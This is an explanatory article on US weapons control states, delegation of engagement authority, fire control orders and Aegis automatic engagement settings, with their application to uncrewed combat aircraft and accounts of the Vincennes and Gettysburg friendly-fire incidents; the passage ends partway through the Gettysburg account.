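# Weapons control status for uncrewed combat aircraft

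## The three control states and the aircraft they would govern

A weapons control status, or control state for short, is a standing order that sets the conditions under which fighter aircraft and air defense weapons may open fire. US forces use three: weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold. A commander declares one of them for a particular area and time, so the units there know what they may shoot at before anything appears on their screens. Air defense crews need such an order because they have little time and often poor information. If they had to ask about every radar contact, the answer might come too late, but if they never had to ask, they might shoot down an aircraft from their own side.

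Weapons free, tight and hold were defined with crews in mind, although some ship and ground systems can also detect and engage targets automatically. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and use onboard software to carry out a pilot's orders. Once those aircraft carry live missiles, someone will have to decide what each state means for them.

### What each state permits

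The main public source for the definitions is *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Publication 3-01, 2017), a doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under weapons free, the least restrictive state, units may engage any target "not positively identified as friendly" under the current rules of engagement, the directives on when and how units may use force. Under weapons tight, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under those rules. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or when proper higher authority orders it.

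Weapons free and weapons tight differ mainly in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Air defenders keep a digital record, called a track, of each object they detect and give it an identity such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Units may fire on an unknown track under weapons free, but under weapons tight they must wait for a hostile declaration, in which a person or a machine labels the track hostile. Read literally, weapons free would also allow units to fire on an airliner labeled neutral, since neutral is not friendly. The rules of engagement have to protect the airliner, so the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to keep those rules consistent with their air defense plans wherever international air corridors are concerned. Weapons hold is the most restrictive state, because units may not fire even on a track labeled hostile unless it threatens them or they are ordered to fire.

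Weapons tight is the normal state. Its strictness depends on what counts as identification, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recognize two broad kinds. Positive identification relies on physical evidence: visual recognition by a pilot, a coded reply to an electronic query, the aircraft's point of origin, or characteristics that a sensor can recognize without the target's cooperation. Under procedural identification, defenders presume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to its assigned routes, altitudes and headings, and they may presume that it is hostile if it breaks those rules and nothing else identifies it. A damaged friendly jet returning off its route with a dead radio could therefore qualify as a target even under weapons tight, if the rules of engagement were permissive enough. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge this danger and leave the standard of evidence to the commander, who may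 lower it during a mass raid so that no attacker gets through.

Units may defend themselves under all three states. The definition of weapons hold expressly allows it, and under every state unit commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs add a note to weapons free and weapons tight that a unit under direct threat from a missile may normally engage it, "friend or foe". In the joint manual, self-defense includes the defense of other US forces in the vicinity. U.S. Air Force doctrine also treats self-defense as inherent in all weapon control procedures, but there it "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the special instructions for each operation. Those instructions therefore determine whether a unit under weapons hold may fire to defend a neighboring unit.

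Commanders may set different states for different weapons and different parts of the sky. They may also set one state for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft and cruise missiles, so a battery can be weapons free against ballistic missiles while weapons tight against aircraft. The Joint Chiefs also describe weapons free zones around key government infrastructure, with the surrounding areas kept at weapons tight or weapons hold. A fighter that crosses such a boundary may come under a new state even though nobody has changed an order. This can happen to an aircraft several times in one flight, but it seldom happens to a missile battery because batteries rarely move.

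These definitions date from April 2017, and a newer edition exists. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* compares Air Force doctrine with a version of Joint Publication 3-01 dated 6 April 2023. The changes it attributes to the new edition are minor changes in terminology, such as "achieving" for "attaining" in the definition of combat identification, and none concerns the control states. This is weak evidence that the definitions stayed the same, because the summary covers only what the Air Force altered in its own manual. The 2023 text does not appear to be public. The web page for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Operations Series* offers only a volume on joint campaigns and refers readers to a restricted site for the rest. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), an August manual on defense against drones, still has battalions pass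 a weapon control status down to their companies, so the status remained in use after the revision. Until the newer edition becomes available, the 2017 wording is the best public guide, though the new wording may differ slightly.

### One unknown aircraft

Soldiers and commentators easily confuse the control state with the rules of engagement, the air defense warning condition, engagement authority and fire control orders. A hypothetical example shows what each one determines.

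Suppose a missile battery and two patrolling fighters defend an air base under weapons tight. A radar finds an aircraft 80 kilometers away, flying low and outside the published routes. The aircraft does not send the coded reply that friendly aircraft send automatically when queried. The operators open a track and label it unknown.

The regional commander now raises the air defense warning condition from yellow to red. The warning condition expresses how likely an attack is. White means an attack is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or in progress. The condition does not authorize anyone to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specify that a change of warning condition should not automatically prescribe a particular action, though they list the control state among the things a commander should then reconsider. At our air base the commander keeps the control state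 at tight, so the battery still may not shoot at the unknown aircraft.

The rules of engagement (ROE) determine what would make the aircraft hostile. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* describes them as reflecting legal constraints and political imperatives, and they bind both the commander who sets the control state and the crew who obeys it. They may forbid the fighters to fire at a target beyond visual range or across an international border. Changing the state from tight to free would lift neither ban, since even weapons free allows fire only in accordance with the rules. Official usage sometimes blurs the distinction between the rules and control states. In one passage on battalion planning, the U.S. Army treats warnings and control states as examples of "ROE guidance". The label does little harm in a staff checklist, but it hides that the rules set the outer limit on force,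 while the control state is a setting that a commander can change within that limit.

The aircraft turns toward the base and accelerates. An officer with the authority to assign identities judges that the criteria are met and declares the aircraft hostile. Under weapons tight, the declaration makes the aircraft a permissible target. Under weapons free, the battery could have fired earlier, while the track was still unknown, provided the rules of engagement allowed it. Under weapons hold, the declaration alone would not permit the battery to fire.

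Someone must still decide to fire on a particular target, and the power to do so is called engagement authority. It starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, the officer who runs air defense for the whole force. It may then be delegated further, and how far depends partly on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the lowest-level short-range units hold the authority for cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft, while the authority for enemy aircraft normally stays with the commander of an air defense sector or higher. The U.S. Air Force notes that when means of identification are limited, the lowest tactical level to hold it may be a control and reporting center, the radar and command post that manages a sector of airspace. Such a center could send one of the fighters to intercept our aircraft before anyone had permission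 to fire, because under doctrine the authority to commit a weapon is separate from the authority to use it.

A unit that is "weapons free" may still need permission to fire, depending on who holds engagement authority. Under what doctrine calls centralized control, the normal mode against aircraft, a battery must request permission from a higher headquarters for each track, even when the control state would allow the shot. Under decentralized control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a reason to, such as protecting a friendly aircraft or stopping two units from firing at the same target. Only in this mode does the control state let a crew fire without asking first.

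In our case the center gives the order "engage", and the battery launches. This is a fire control order, which applies to one act of firing, whereas a control state lasts until somebody changes it. Seconds later the intercepting pilot gets a clear look and reports that the target is a friendly transport with an electrical failure. The center can now give one of two orders. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against that target but lets missiles already in the air continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing, and it also requires the crew to keep missiles in flight from hitting the target, if that is technically possible. Only the second order might save the transport from a missile already launched. "Hold fire" is easily confused with the control state "weapons hold". A crew that receives "weapons hold" knows what it may do from now on, but not necessarily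 what to do about a missile it has just launched.

The Joint Chiefs define fire control orders only for surface-to-air units. For fighters, a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft normally points out targets and directs the fighters toward an intercept. The control state, however, covers both fighters and surface weapons, including small arms, which makes it relevant to uncrewed aircraft.

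### Uncrewed wingmen

An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft with no one on board that flies with crewed aircraft. Its own software carries out orders from their crews, so nobody flies it by remote control in the ordinary sense. The US Air Force calls it a collaborative combat aircraft. In October 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported an Air Force demonstration in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, and the jet's software worked out the maneuvers and the simulated combat tasks. Anduril and General Atomics both won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and a fleet of 1,000 in total.

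The 2017 wording suggests that a control state already applies to uncrewed combat aircraft. The state governs "fighters", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not add that a fighter must have a pilot in it. The Air Force's designation YFQ-44A also supports this reading, since the F stands for fighter and the Q for an uncrewed aircraft. An armed wingman patrolling over a friendly air base would be doing a fighter's job in a fighter's airspace, and it would be odd if the order bound the crewed jet beside it but not the wingman. However, this argument rests on wording, and the Joint Chiefs probably did not have uncrewed aircraft that fire weapons in mind when they defined the states. When they define the zones in which fighters have the main responsibility for engagements, they mention uncrewed aircraft as threats for the fighters to shoot at.

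The control states also apply to the wingman as a possible target, and its lack of a crew may put it at greater risk. If a short-range unit mistakes a returning wingman for an enemy drone, that unit may have the authority to fire, whereas a sector commander would normally have to approve firing on a misidentified crewed jet.

Even if the states do apply, their definitions depend on human judgment at several points. The phrase "identified as hostile" does not specify whether the flight lead (the pilot who commands the group in the air) must make the identification or the wingman's software may. Self-defense is a harder problem because the right belongs to unit commanders and is usually justified as a way to protect people. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to protect, yet weapons hold, read literally, would let a "unit" under attack shoot back.

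The word "autonomous" can also cause confusion. In the 2017 manual, fighters conduct intercepts autonomously when their pilots act without a controller's direction. A missile battery operates autonomously when it has lost all communications with its headquarters. The firing unit's commander then "assumes full responsibility" for weapons and engagements, and continues under the existing rules of engagement, the last control state and any earlier directives. If this rule were applied word for word to an uncrewed wingman that had lost its link, the aircraft would have a standing permission to fire and nobody on board to take responsibility.

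## Who sets the state, and how a change reaches the units that fire

An officer senior to the battery commander normally chooses the control state. The battery commander takes full responsibility for the battery's fire only when its communications have failed. The senior officer's decision passes through several headquarters before it reaches the crew, so the crew may still be working under the old state after the officer has chosen a new one.

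### The chain of delegation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the area air defense commander responsible for setting the control state across the joint force, and allow that officer to delegate the authority. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, normally gives the post to the head of the service component that has both the most air and missile defense forces and the means to direct them in real time.

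In a large operation, the joint force commander may approve dividing the area into regions and sectors, each with its own air defense commander. These commanders work from existing air control organizations within the services, and some may be aboard ships. They normally receive some or all of the area commander's powers to identify tracks, commit weapons and authorize engagements. Authority over the control state, warnings and fire control orders can pass further down, to the tactical level. According to the U.S. Air Force, the area commander sets the conditions and limits within which subordinate control centers may use this authority, taking into account the threat level and the complexity of the engagements.

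The details belong in the area air defense plan, which the area commander writes and the joint force commander approves. The Joint Chiefs' model plan has separate tabs for control states, fire control orders and self-defense criteria. General doctrine therefore shows who could receive the authority to change a state, but only the plan and orders for a particular operation show who has it.

The officer who sets a battery's control state usually does not command the battery. Army missile units normally support the air defense of a joint force. Under the Army's main air defense manual (U.S. Army, 2020), Army commanders command air defense artillery, but control over its fire follows the joint force commander's directives and the authorities delegated under them. A battery may therefore take its movement orders from an Army brigade and its control state from an Air Force sector commander.

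An Army air defense artillery fire control officer connects the two chains, serving as the single point of contact between the Army's fire direction centers and the joint headquarters that controls their fire. At brigade level, the officer usually works in the sector's control center, next to the people who direct the fighters, and has voice and data connections to the battalion. The Joint Chiefs want the officer to have a dedicated position with a display of the shared air picture, to prevent errors in clearances to fire.

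### Why engagement authority depends on the target

The level of command that holds engagement authority depends partly on the target and can change during an operation. The main considerations are how much time the defenders have and how likely they are to hit the wrong target.

For aircraft, doctrine favors keeping the authority at a high level. The Joint Chiefs advise a control center to retain it as long as the center can adequately manage the battle. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a manual for units that must defend themselves against air attack, leaves identification and engagement authority with the highest echelon that can manage the engagements. A sector headquarters can compare tracks from many sensors and knows more than a single battery about where friendly aircraft should be. Asking it for permission takes time, but the rules of engagement for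 aircraft may allow for the delay.

Ballistic missiles leave much less time to respond, and their distinctive path makes a crew less likely to mistake one for a friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs therefore want engagement authority at the lowest practical level, and in their example the missile batteries hold it.

Cruise missiles are a harder case because they fly through the same airspace as aircraft. The Joint Chiefs still want rules of engagement that normally allow immediate fire once defenders detect a cruise missile, because of its flight profile, its possible warhead and the need to react quickly. They also accept that low-flying cruise missiles may force a commander to let fighters and surface batteries engage in the same airspace, at some risk to friendly aircraft. Similarly, a short-range crew with authority to fire on cruise missiles without asking has a better chance of stopping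 one, but no one at a higher level checks whether the track really is a missile.

Authority can stay at a high level even when warning is short. The ground-based interceptors that defend the US homeland against ballistic missiles require positive direction from an authority delegated by the President. The Joint Chiefs describe this as the one exception to decentralized execution in missile defense.

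### Can a subordinate tighten a state but not loosen it?

Doctrine has a rule that lets subordinate commanders depart from a higher commander's setting in only one direction, but it applies to air defense warnings, not weapons control states. Regional and sector commanders may issue a higher warning for their areas than the area air defense commander has issued, but not a lower one. The U.S. Army extends the rule to any commander who has coordinated with the area commander and obtained approval.

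Neither the Joint Chiefs nor the Army includes a one-way rule like the one for warnings where they define control states. The Joint Chiefs write only that the authority to set the state originates with the area air defense commander, who can delegate it. On this wording, a sector commander could properly change the state only after receiving that authority, and could then move it in either direction within the limits of the delegation. Other Army or Marine Corps manuals may contain a one-way rule for control states, and an area commander could write one into the plan, but the rule for warnings does not establish that one exists.

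There is also a reason to treat warnings and weapons control status differently. A needlessly high warning mostly reduces a unit's time for rest and maintenance, since crews cannot stay at high alert indefinitely. A needless weapons hold could let a bomber reach an airfield that other commanders expected the battery to protect. Tightening weapons control reduces the danger of friendly fire, but it may not be safer for the force as a whole.

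### Modes of control

A commander who wants a closer check on a battery's fire can change the mode of control without changing the control state. Under centralized control, the battery asks permission to fire on every track, which protects friendly aircraft. Under decentralized control, the higher echelon intervenes only when necessary, an approach the Joint Chiefs call "management by exception". A battery is then more likely to fire as soon as a hostile aircraft or missile comes within range.

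In their chapter on command, the Joint Chiefs call decentralized control the normal mode for surface-based air defense, but in the chapter on defensive operations they call centralized control normal for engaging aircraft. The two statements are compatible if decentralized control is the general practice and aircraft are the exception. The target matters as much as the general label in working out what "weapons tight" allows a particular crew to do.

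The Joint Chiefs reserve the third mode, autonomous operation, for a firing unit that has lost voice, data link and tactical chat with its higher headquarters. A battery that loses only its data link is not autonomous, because headquarters can still reach it by radio. The Army counts only centralized and decentralized control as modes and treats autonomous operations as a separate category. It also requires the unit to have lost contact with adjacent echelons as well as higher ones. A battery that has lost contact with higher headquarters but can still talk to a neighboring battalion would therefore be autonomous under the joint definition but not under the Army's, perhaps because the neighbor could relay orders. The joint manual normally takes precedence when a service manual conflicts with it.

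An autonomous unit keeps to the last control state and orders it received, but the Army also requires it to carry out any changes that headquarters scheduled before communications failed. The unit makes these changes at the appointed time, without a reminder or confirmation. This rule covers rules of engagement and "supplemental fire control measures". It probably also covers control states, since the Army lists them as a category of rules of engagement.

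This makes planned changes much more reliable than improvised ones. If a commander has ordered weapons hold from 0400 to 0430 to let aircraft return, a battery that loses contact at 0345 should still hold its fire during that half hour and then return to weapons tight. If the commander decides on the hold only at 0350, the order will not reach the battery, and the crew will continue under weapons tight, believing the commander still wants it. The Joint Chiefs' model plan therefore includes prepared responses to lost communications.

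### A change from tight to hold

A change also takes several steps in the ordinary case, when communications are working. Suppose the sector around our air base is at weapons tight and a group of strike aircraft is coming home. Some have battle damage and no longer answer electronic queries correctly. The sector commander, who holds delegated authority over the control state, worries that someone will declare one of these aircraft hostile.

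Weapons hold would reduce that danger, but enemy aircraft may follow a returning formation to hide behind it. The Joint Chiefs describe patrolling fighters that inspect returning strike packages for this reason. The commander could rely on the fighters alone and keep the batteries at weapons tight. Here the commander orders weapons hold, but only against aircraft, in one part of the sector and for 20 minutes. The state for ballistic missiles does not change.

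A fire control watch officer at the sector headquarters is responsible for passing updated firing orders to the units and warning the commander about the tactical effects of a change. For Army units, the order would plausibly go through the brigade's fire control officer to the battalion's tactical director, and then to the batteries. Controllers would tell the patrolling fighters separately by radio.

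According to the Joint Chiefs, US forces generally pass the control state by voice and tactical chat rather than over tactical data links, the radio networks that carry standard machine-readable messages between units. The area air defense plan and later orders should specify the method for each operation. The Joint Chiefs do not explain the preference, but they warn elsewhere that units implement data link messages differently and that operators may not all see the same identification information. A spoken order avoids that problem, though a listener can mishear or miss it.

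The commander also needs to know that the units have received the order. The Joint Chiefs set out an acknowledgment procedure for temporary transfers of authority, such as the power to identify or engage targets. If a control center on the ground hands its sector duties to a radar aircraft, the center, the aircraft, and the fighters and missile units under them all acknowledge the transfer. The next higher headquarters also notifies and acknowledges. They all repeat these steps when the ground center takes the duties back.

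The Joint Chiefs do not prescribe the same procedure where they describe control states, so a commander would have to rely on the plan or on unit practice. It would make sense to copy the procedure, with each battery repeating the new state and the battalion reporting when all of them had done so. Until the last reply arrived, some batteries in the sector would be at weapons hold and others still at weapons tight, and the strike aircraft would be safer outside the range of any battery that had not replied.

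Once a crew has the order, it may fire at aircraft only in self-defense or when the sector headquarters orders it to. After 20 minutes the state returns to weapons tight, even for a battery that has since lost contact.

In their account of control states, the Joint Chiefs give no figure for how long such a change should take. They are more specific about readiness, which planners normally express in numbers and time for weapons, and in minutes until they can transmit for sensors. A figure for control states would have to cover the decision, each relay and the last acknowledgment, and it would vary with the number of units and the quality of their communications. Even a short delay matters, because an aircraft flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute. A strike formation could enter a battery's range before the order to hold arrived.

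### Fire control orders and missiles already in flight

A change to weapons hold does not affect a missile that a crew has already launched, so headquarters must use a fire control order to deal with that missile. Fire control orders apply regardless of the current control state. An "engage" order can make a battery fire under weapons hold, and a "hold fire" order can stop it from firing at a particular target under weapons free. Higher echelons use these orders most often when they are monitoring batteries under decentralized control.

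The Joint Chiefs list three primary orders. The Army's list is longer, but some types of unit cannot use every order on it.

| Order | What it means for the crew | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Fire at the specified target to destroy it | Not applicable |
| Cover | Track the target and be ready to fire if directed | Not specified |
| Cease fire | Do not fire, but keep tracking the target | Continue to intercept |
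| Cease engagement | Stop the firing sequence against the target | Continue to intercept |
| Engage hold | Keep a system in automatic mode from engaging the target | Continue to intercept |
| Hold fire | Stop the engagement in an emergency | Divert or destroy them, if technically possible |
| Stop fire | Pause because of an unsafe condition inside the unit | Not specified |

"Cease engagement" is suitable when another launch would be wasteful but a hit by a missile already in flight would do no harm. The Joint Chiefs treat "cease fire" as another name for the same order. The Army distinguishes the two and normally uses "cease fire" to keep two weapon systems from engaging the same aircraft. This difference could cause confusion in a joint force, but a missile in the air continues toward its target under either order.

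The condition "if technically possible" limits what "hold fire" can achieve, because diverting or destroying a missile requires a way to control it after launch. A crew may have no way to control a missile that guides itself, and even a crew that can control its missile may receive the order too late.

"Engage hold" applies only to Patriot and THAAD, two Army missile defense systems that can operate in an automatic mode. It lets people exclude one target while the system continues to engage others. "Stop fire" is unusual because anyone in the unit who notices an unsafe condition can give it, and the engagement may resume once the crew corrects the problem. It is the only order on the list that depends on the state of the equipment rather than on somebody's judgment about the target.

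The Army allows electronic as well as spoken fire control orders. A battery could therefore receive an electronic order to stop one engagement, while the standing weapons control status that governs all its engagements would normally arrive by voice or chat.

### The 2026 NATO proposal

In an alliance, national governments add another layer to the chain of delegation. In June 2026 Politico reported that NATO members were considering wider powers for the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the US general Alexus Grynkewich. According to tportal's *Alarm u Bruxellesu*, a Croatian account of the report, he would be able to move military assets and set readiness levels without every member's prior approval. The plan would also add NATO's missile defense systems to the air policing missions that fighters fly. Drones had entered Poland and Romania, and other aircraft had violated Estonian airspace.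 Members had been discussing looser restrictions since October 2025 and hoped to approve the changes at a summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July.

*ЗМІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, describes the same proposal more broadly, as giving the commander more freedom to shoot down drones. The specific powers in the Croatian account concern where units are and how ready they are, although European Pravda's description sounds like a change in permission to fire. A battery that has moved to Romania and raised its alert level can react sooner, but neither step gives it permission to fire at an unidentified drone.

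Nothing in these accounts indicates that the proposal covers control states. According to haqqin.az's *Гринкевич будет сбивать дроны без разрешения*, an Azerbaijani summary of the Politico report, each member state currently decides how others may use its weapons, and some allies complained that these "national caveats" slowed the response to air threats. If such restrictions remain, batteries from different countries could receive the same control state but have different permission to fire, because each must also obey its own government's rules.

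It is also unclear whether the members adopted the proposal. Altman's *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (2026) reported in September that a new NATO air defense plan was being put into effect, but this may not be the June proposal. Later that month, Grynkewich told Reuters that he had the authorities he needed to deter aggression against the alliance (Military Times, *US to provide critical but more limited capabilities to NATO*, 2026). He did not say whether they included the powers discussed in June, and his statement does not show that he can set one control state for every ally's weapons.

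## Control states and automatic engagement in Aegis

The crew of a warship receives its control state from outside the ship, much as a missile battery does. If the ship carries the Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, computers and missiles, the software may also hold rules about which tracks to engage. The crew can set Aegis to do anything from displaying tracks to launching missiles without a further human command. The crew therefore has to reconcile an order such as "weapons tight" with settings it entered earlier, perhaps under a different order.

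### From detection to launch

A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides a combat system's work into detection, tracking and identification, matching threats with weapons, and engagement. In Aegis, detection begins with the AN/SPY radar, which can search the sky, follow more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. When the radar picks up an object, the system opens a track and records the object's position, altitude, course and speed. The ship can also query the object electronically and wait for a coded reply, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF).

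A person or the software assigns each track an identity. If the track looks like a threat, Aegis works out how a missile could intercept it and selects a weapon. The missile leaves a vertical launcher and flies toward the target with guidance from the ship's radar. The crew then checks whether it hit and may fire again. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that Aegis can go through this whole sequence without human intervention, but that the US Navy deliberately requires a person to act before the last step.

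The crew fights the ship from the combat information center. In *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Calfee (2003) modeled the team that works there. Separate sailors handle radar, identification, electronic signals, data links and missiles. They report to a tactical action officer, who can order the ship to fire a missile or order a fighter to look at an unknown aircraft.

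### What people do in each mode

Aegis crews use "doctrine" to mean rules stored in the ship's computers, not the manuals of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Calfee lists five types. IFF doctrine automatically sends the electronic query to tracks in a chosen area. Identification doctrine assigns identities, and Drop-Track doctrine removes false contacts such as weather clutter from the screens. The other two, Auto-Standard Missile (Auto-SM) and Auto-Special, concern weapons.

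*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what Aegis and its users do in each control state.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and follows tracks | Identify each track and decide whether to fire |
| IFF, identification and Drop-Track doctrine | Queries tracks, labels them and removes false ones | Check the labels and decide whether to fire |
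| Auto-SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Carry out the engagement by hand |
| Auto-Special | Engages and fires at tracks that meet the criteria | Watch, and halt the engagement if necessary |

Calfee distinguishes the two weapons doctrines less sharply. He writes that weapons doctrine either readies the missiles and leaves someone to press the "Fire" button or completes the engagement itself, depending on what the crew has specified. This fits the table if Auto-SM requires someone to press the button and Auto-Special does not. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because Kahn and colleagues took their description of Aegis from Calfee's thesis and a 1991 Navy training manual. Newer versions of the software may behave differently.

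Crews can combine these settings in different ways. They can activate the three identification doctrines separately or together, so a ship may label tracks automatically while its crew makes every decision to fire. Auto-Special applies only to tracks that meet its criteria, so knowing that a ship is "in Auto-Special" reveals little about what it would shoot at. The crew could, for example, use it against very fast, low missiles from one direction and handle everything else by hand.

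The ship may also carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a last line of defense and has its own radar and fire control. Calfee describes several modes for it, from manual to fully automatic. A crew that changed only its Aegis doctrine after receiving a new control state could therefore leave the gun in the mode set under the old one.

### A worked example

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that an operator enters at a console. According to Montgomery, its conditions can include a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The table below applies an invented statement to two invented tracks. If a track meets all of that statement's conditions, Aegis engages it.

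| Condition | Required value | Incoming missile | Returning fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hostile | Hostile | Unknown |
| IFF response | No valid friendly reply | No reply | No reply, because of a fault |
| Bearing from the ship | 040 to 100 degrees | 070 degrees | 075 degrees |
| Range | Under 25 km | 24 km | 24 km |
| Altitude | Under 100 m | 15 m | 600 m |
| Speed toward the ship | Over 800 km/h | 1,000 km/h | 450 km/h |

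The missile meets all six conditions, so Aegis would fire under Auto-Special. The fighter fails the identity, altitude and speed conditions. If the crew widened the identity condition to "hostile or unknown", the fighter would still fail the other two. But if the pilot then dropped to 80 meters and accelerated to escape an enemy, the fighter would meet all six, and Aegis would fire at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

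Whether keeping the condition at "hostile" is safer depends largely on how a track gets that label. If the crew has also entered an identification statement that labels any low, fast, silent and approaching track hostile, the escaping fighter would receive the label automatically, and the weapons statement would act on it. The identity condition would add no independent check, because it would rest on the same measurements as the other conditions. Calfee notes that crews typically use identification doctrine less dangerously, to recognize neutral aircraft such as airliners, whose movements are fairly predictable.

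Automatic firing is attractive because it saves time. The missile in the example would reach the ship in about 86 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, it would take about 24 seconds, and in that time the crew would have to notice the track, identify it, report it and decide how to respond. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack in which a destroyer's crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the first impact. The story shows why she thinks the Navy could lose a ship by insisting on human approval, though it is an argument rather than evidence.

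### Who controls the statements, and how to stop a launch

The ship's own crew writes the statements. Montgomery explains that before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region, and the Aegis operators write general rules as well as rules for particular threats. They should update these rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats. In Calfee's account, the watch team also chooses and enters the parameters, and his simulation assigns the skill of using Aegis doctrine to the combat systems coordinator.

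Neither names an officer who must approve a finished statement or order its activation. That officer is most likely the captain, because the captain answers for the use of the ship's weapons. A slide from a Navy command course, *BATTLE ORDERS*, advises captains to specify in writing how much freedom the tactical action officer has to release weapons. It also recommends using engagement criteria or planned responses to get weapons ready. The slide does not mention doctrine statements, but a captain could use the same orders to say which ones the watch may activate.

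Montgomery interviewed officers and sailors who had worked with Aegis. They believed that a human, specifically the captain, should always make the decision to use lethal force. They also distrusted the system's automatic operation. Operators did not fully understand how several doctrine statements interact, and an operator who cannot predict their combined effect cannot be sure that it complies with the ordered control state. Operators also knew that coastlines and unsettled weather can make a radar show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do.

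The crew has several ways to prevent or stop a launch:

- Under manual control or Auto-SM, nobody presses the button.
- Under Auto-Special, a user can halt an engagement that the system has begun.
- A keyed switch, called the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the launchers themselves, whatever the software has decided.

The switch is the most dependable of these controls because it does not require anyone to find and correct a faulty rule. But it prevents a necessary launch as effectively as a mistaken one. None of them by itself recalls a missile already in the air.

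### Translating an order into settings

The available evidence suggests that the crew must change the ship's settings by hand to carry out an outside order. The Navy's manual specification refers to the "manual insertion" of doctrine to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions. Calfee and Montgomery also describe people entering doctrine statements at consoles, and neither mentions a control state that changes them directly. US forces generally send the control state by voice and chat, so somebody aboard has to hear or read it, work out what it means for the active statements, and change them if necessary.

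Under weapons free, the crew might allow a statement to cover unknown tracks as well as hostile ones, if the rules of engagement permit it. Under weapons tight, the crew would restrict the statement to tracks identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, the crew would turn off automatic firing except under a narrow statement covering missiles about to hit the ship. This translation is hypothetical but uses only conditions Aegis can recognize.

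Many useful doctrine statements against missiles might rely on speed, altitude and direction, with no identity condition. Under weapons tight, such a statement complies with the order only if the rules of engagement accept those movements as proof of hostility, or if the ship is firing in self-defense. Aegis can compare a track's speed with a threshold, but someone must have decided beforehand that meeting the threshold counts as hostile.

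Weapons hold has no exact equivalent among the ship's controls either. A captain might turn the key of the Fire Inhibit Switch to prevent an unauthorized launch, but until someone turned it back, the switch would also prevent firing in self-defense, which weapons hold allows. Leaving a self-defense statement active would let the ship defend itself, but the system would then determine whether the ship was under attack.

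A brief weapons hold for returning aircraft, like the 20-minute one at the air base, would make the crew's work harder. If the crew defines the protected area by its bearing from the ship, the definition becomes wrong as the ship moves. Montgomery includes map coordinates among the possible conditions, so the crew could fix the area in place, but it would still have to change every statement that applied there and restore them all afterward. If the crew forgot to change one, Aegis could fire under a permission that the commander had withdrawn.

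Aegis is nevertheless the closest precedent for a machine-readable control state. Its doctrine statements show that software can act on much of what a weapons control order contains: an area, a type of target, an identity and a permission to fire. People still have to keep those conditions consistent with the commander's order. A ship has a combat systems team to do this during an operation, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard who can.

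### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Nearly 300 people died. Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis. It was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew also knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

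The analysis that Kahn and colleagues rely on found that Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but crew members reported a descending military one. On this account, human judgment failed, and the crew fired despite what its own system showed. Correct data can still be hard to use, however, and Kahn and colleagues mention later Navy research on decisions under stress that also pointed to the design of the Aegis displays and to people's tendency to favor information that confirms what they already believe.

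Kahn and colleagues do not give the control state, the Aegis mode, the time available or the name of the person who decided to fire. The control state may not have mattered much, because once the crew had identified the airliner as an attacking fighter, weapons tight would have allowed them to fire, and even weapons hold would have allowed self-defense. Automatic engagement might not have fired on the airliner if its criteria had required a descending or hostile track, but we can't know without the ship's settings.

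### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched a missile at each of two American F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea as they returned to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg was the air defense command ship for the carrier's group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

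Both people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The second missile missed by about 30 meters. The crew of the second jet saw its motor burn out before it passed behind them and fell into the sea. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated before impact, so it is unclear whether someone disabled it or it failed to reach the jet.

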